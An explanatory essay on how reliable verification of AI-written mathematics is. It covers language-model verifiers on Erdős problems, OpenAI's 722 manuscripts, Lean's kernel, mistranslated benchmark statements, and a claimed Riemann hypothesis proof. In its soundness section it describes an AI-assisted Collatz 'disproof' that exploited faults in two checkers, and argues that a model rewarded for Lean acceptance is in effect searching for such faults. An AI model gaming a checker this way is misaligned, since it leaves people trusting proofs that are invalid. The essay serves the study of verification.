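Open research problems have no answer key, so specialists have to read the solutions a verifier passed to learn how often it passes flawed ones. Few specialists have time for this. Google DeepMind organized one such review in the winter of 2025–26 and published the counts.

### Erdős problems that a verifier judged solved

In December 2025, the company ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database then listed as open. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in language-model verifier screens them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 solutions passed as potentially correct. Mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of them and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

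| Grade | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Therefore, 31.5 percent of the accepted solutions were correct if any valid argument counts, and 6.5 percent were correct if the solution has to answer the question Erdős meant to ask.

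The team didn't grade the solutions the verifier rejected, so its pass rate and detection rate are unknown, but the counts still put an upper limit on how informative its acceptances were. If Aletheia produced one solution per problem and the verifier rejected no correct ones, then 63 of 688 solutions were correct, leaving out the ambiguous cases, and the verifier accepted 137 of the 625 flawed ones, or 22 percent. The likelihood ratio of acceptance would be about 4.6, and any correct solution among the rejected ones would lower it.

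The grades are not perfectly reliable either. Most of the mathematicians who first filtered the solutions were not specialists in the problems they graded, and the team accepted noisier judgments in order to work faster, so the 137 may include a few sound solutions. Specialists also disagreed about Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which justified an important deduction by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Of the five mathematicians who graded it, four found this acceptable and one thought it too loose to count as a proof. They still disagreed after discussing it.

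The 50 valid but irrelevant solutions mostly came from misread or badly stated problems. Some technical terms, such as "convolution", have more than one accepted meaning, and Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the database's conventions. In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. For Problem 75, the database had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the nontrivial problem as worded. But outside experts pointed out that the paper's wording was wrong, which no check of the solution's steps could have revealed.

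A valid answer to the right question may still not be new. Of the 13, five pointed to solutions already in print, four rediscovered published ones, and four seemed new, though two of those answered only part of the problem. The count of new solutions was once nine. It fell because people found earlier publications, but the mathematics in the solutions remained correct.

### Later proofs that experts examined

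Two months after the Erdős run, several AI developers attempted First Proof's ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

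Experts have also upheld a major result in full. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had used methods from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. One of them, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the argument to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

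This case shows that a model can produce a sound proof of a hard theorem, but it provides little evidence about the precision of any verifier, because OpenAI chose to announce that result and nine mathematicians examined it. The Erdős review, by contrast, covered nearly everything that one verifier had passed, including failures that a company would normally leave unpublished.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

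On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough to publish. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

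The amount of checking varied between manuscripts. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results come with a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

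The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae cites a report in *Scientific American* that outside experts found it.

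The three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) don't give an error rate, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so a single mistake can invalidate several. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said he was not surprised that an error had spread this way, and that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts verified in Lean.

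OpenAI had taken more care with a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which provides a Lean proof for each of its ten results.

Readers can't easily check a proof by asking another language model. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known October results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That verdict is weak evidence against the result, because language models often reject sound arguments on hard problems. A senior colleague of Lee's could not tell whether the proof in a different manuscript was right, though he knew the problem well. He found the manuscript so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal referee.

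*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics, advises against pooling records of AI work on Erdős problems, because screening by a language model, expert review and formal checking "support different claims". The claim a formal check supports depends on how the checker works.

### How a formal proof checker works

Lean, the system used in most of the 2026 cases, represents a proof as an object that a program can inspect completely. A very small theorem can illustrate the procedure: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

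1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean's language. Here it is P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies".
2. The author writes a proof, usually as a list of short commands. Lean's front end converts the commands into a proof term, which records every step of the construction. Here the term is a function that takes a proof h of P ∧ Q and returns a pair made of h's second part followed by its first.
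3. The kernel, a small program with fixed rules, works out what the term proves. Since h proves P ∧ Q, its second part proves Q and its first part proves P. The pair therefore proves Q ∧ P, and the whole function proves P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P.
4. The kernel compares this result with the statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the author had returned the two parts in their original order, the term would prove P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q. The kernel would reject the proof because this differs from the statement.

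Longer proofs also use theorems that others have already proved, mostly from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. The flawed cosine solution from the start relied on the false identity cos(180° − θ) = cos θ. Mathlib's theorem on this expression has −cos θ on the right side, so the kernel would not accept a term built from that theorem as proof of the false identity.

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most of Mathlib needs at most three. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third concerns objects formed by grouping equivalent things together. Any other entry needs an explanation, because the list also shows gaps marked with "sorry" and extra axioms that assume the theorem in question.

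Unlike a language model, the kernel can't miss a gap in a proof, because the term must contain a valid construction for every step. If the author skips a case or guesses a formula from examples, that part of the term is missing and the check fails. Convincing prose doesn't affect the result, and the proof's length affects only the computing time.

Rejections are much less informative than acceptances, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found when small models checked their own mathematics. If a proof fails to compile, that formal text is wrong or unfinished, but the mathematical argument behind it may be sound. Many sound arguments never reach a formal checker. Feng and colleagues chose a natural-language verifier partly because Lean covers only a tiny share of the research literature, which restricts the results that a formal proof can use. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven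 formal proof search* describes an agent that needed a proof that Lean accepted before it could claim a solution. The agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Nobody had to search those nine proofs for logical gaps, but someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the problems.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel establishes only that a proof proves its formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of problems used to test theorem-proving models, looking for formal statements that differ from the problems they are supposed to express. *Checking the Checkers* cites this audit as evidence that formal proofs are also subject to verifier error.

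Some formal statements are easier to prove than the original problem. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but the Lean version included only the inequality. Another statement, from the collection CombiBench, was about the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. It assumed that no number below N was a period, which is impossible because zero is below N and shifting by zero places leaves every sequence unchanged. Since no sequence satisfies the assumption, any conclusion about such sequences can be proved, even a false one.

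Lean's arithmetic can also change what a statement means without visible sign. Lean assigns a value to every expression, even where ordinary mathematics has none, so 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is also 0. If a problem asks for a proof that one quantity is never smaller than another, and the translator writes this as "the difference is at least 0" using natural numbers, the formal statement is true whatever the quantities are.

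Other errors make a statement impossible to prove. One ProverBench problem is to prove that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The solution x = 1, y = 4 gives u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The source swapped the variables in the correct expression, u + x√3, which equals 2 + √3 for this solution. The Lean version adds another mistake by leaving out the definition of u. No model can prove such a statement, so these errors lower scores, while errors that make a statement trivial raise them.

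Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. For nearly 400 of these (the paper gives both 398 and 399), the software proved the fault, for example by producing a counterexample. Most of the rest are warnings, such as a division with no stated guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some of those are harmless. The total is not an error rate, since the versions overlap and the same fault can be counted more than once. The checks can also miss faults, because they can't test whether a well-formed statement matches what the problem's author meant.

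The risk is greater when a language model does the translating. *Checking the Checkers* reports on a system that converts a proposed answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right. Kernel faults are unlikely to explain so many errors, so most probably arose in translation.

The best protection is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. *From Solvers to Research* points to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems with fixed, numbered versions of each Lean statement. Members of the Lean community have called for similar challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, which would make it easy to see whether someone has altered the theorem or added an axiom. A program called comparator automates part of this checking by comparing the axioms a proof uses against a conservative set and rejecting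 some unsafe commands.

The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean, and describes the risk as relatively low because most of them involve only integers and elementary operations. A statement in a more abstract field may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a reader must understand all of them to know what it means.

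The original text of Erdős problem 75 was wrong, so even a fixed and faithful statement of it would not have helped. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question.

### Whether the checker is sound

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean's kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, but it can still have bugs, as can the programs around it. Until version 4.20.0, a bug could make one of Lean's search commands report success when no finished proof had gone through the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug.

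A more serious case followed on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

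The proof was invalid. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on July 28 to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of anything.

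The kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain unusual definitions, so an invalid expression there could pass unnoticed. Lean's front end does perform this check, so a proof written in the ordinary way could not have exploited the fault, and the author had to bypass the front end with special code. The developers describe the fault as a programming error that does not affect Lean's underlying logic.

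Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and a newer version had already fixed. The disproof passed both checkers because one of its expressions exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

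The case weakens the usual argument for a second checker, which is that two independent programs are unlikely to have the same fault. Here each program had a different fault, and a person or model produced a proof that triggered both. An author who isn't looking for faults is very unlikely to hit two by accident. But a model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output, and that can try many times, is in effect searching for them. The probability that an accepted formal proof is invalid therefore depends partly on how its author produced it.

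The Lean developers published a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released corrected versions the same day. According to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the fault could also get past comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In the notes, the developers urge anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too, and promise to invest in testing and in more independent checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because that part of its code was adapted from the kernel's.

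This was the second kernel fault that Lean's developers had repaired in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the other with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, dated July 22. In August the developers tightened the rules for definitions further and encouraged all users to upgrade (Lean 2026, notes for version 4.33.1). Other proof assistants have had similar faults. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle, an older system, as one of many.

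Developers now test checkers on a common set of valid and invalid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page reports that an experimental variant of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones. Because people chose these test cases, the result shows mainly that the checker handles the kinds of fault its developers had thought of, and the Collatz disproof used a kind that nobody had yet reported in Lean's kernel. Even if the 49 were a random sample of invalid proofs, the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

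### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2.

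On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed over about six weeks with the company's model Claude. He published it as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Three months earlier, for a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine Claude's work and also produced a Lean proof that passed comparator. The November proof is too long for anyone to read in full, so the evidence that it is correct comes almost entirely from proof checkers.

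The Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement on November 21 that the proof is correct. The organization that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Dozens of people had rebuilt the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

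There is little doubt that the theorem Alpöge proved is the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement is identical to the definition that Mathlib already contained, and two separate comparison tools confirmed the match. A specialist can read the definition in a minute. It is the claim that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one.

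Andrew Sutherland, who had raised concerns about the October manuscripts, published a log of his own checks:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, and another independent checker, con-leche, accepted it in about 3.
- Lean4lean accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that five files had reached.

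He also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This helps confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning, but it does not protect against a faulty checker, because a proof that exploited a kernel fault would yield the equivalent statements just as easily.

Reports differ on how much of the checking was complete. Unwire.hk writes that all the files had passed a second run through Lean's own kernel. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) writes that on November 22 the official kernel's recheck of the full exported proof and an end-to-end check were both still running. The two reports may be describing different procedures, one that checks file by file and one that checks the whole proof at once. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of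 Waterloo, independently repeated the checks and found no errors.

The Collatz case is the main reason for any remaining caution. Lean4lean adds less assurance than it seems to, because it shares code with the official kernel. Nanoda and con-leche add more. To be invalid, the proof would have to exploit a fault in Lean's kernel and further faults in both of these checkers, only four months after developers had begun to look for such faults more intensively. That is very unlikely to happen by accident. The chance that a capable model found such a combination while trying to satisfy Lean is harder to estimate, but the Collatz disproof needed code that bypassed Lean's front end, and reviewers can search for such code without understanding the mathematics.

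A mathematical explanation would provide a different check, since a person who follows the main argument is unlikely to be misled by a software fault. Alpöge says that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof and that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Rubinstein has posted a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not the conjecture's extensions to wider classes of functions.

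As of November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.
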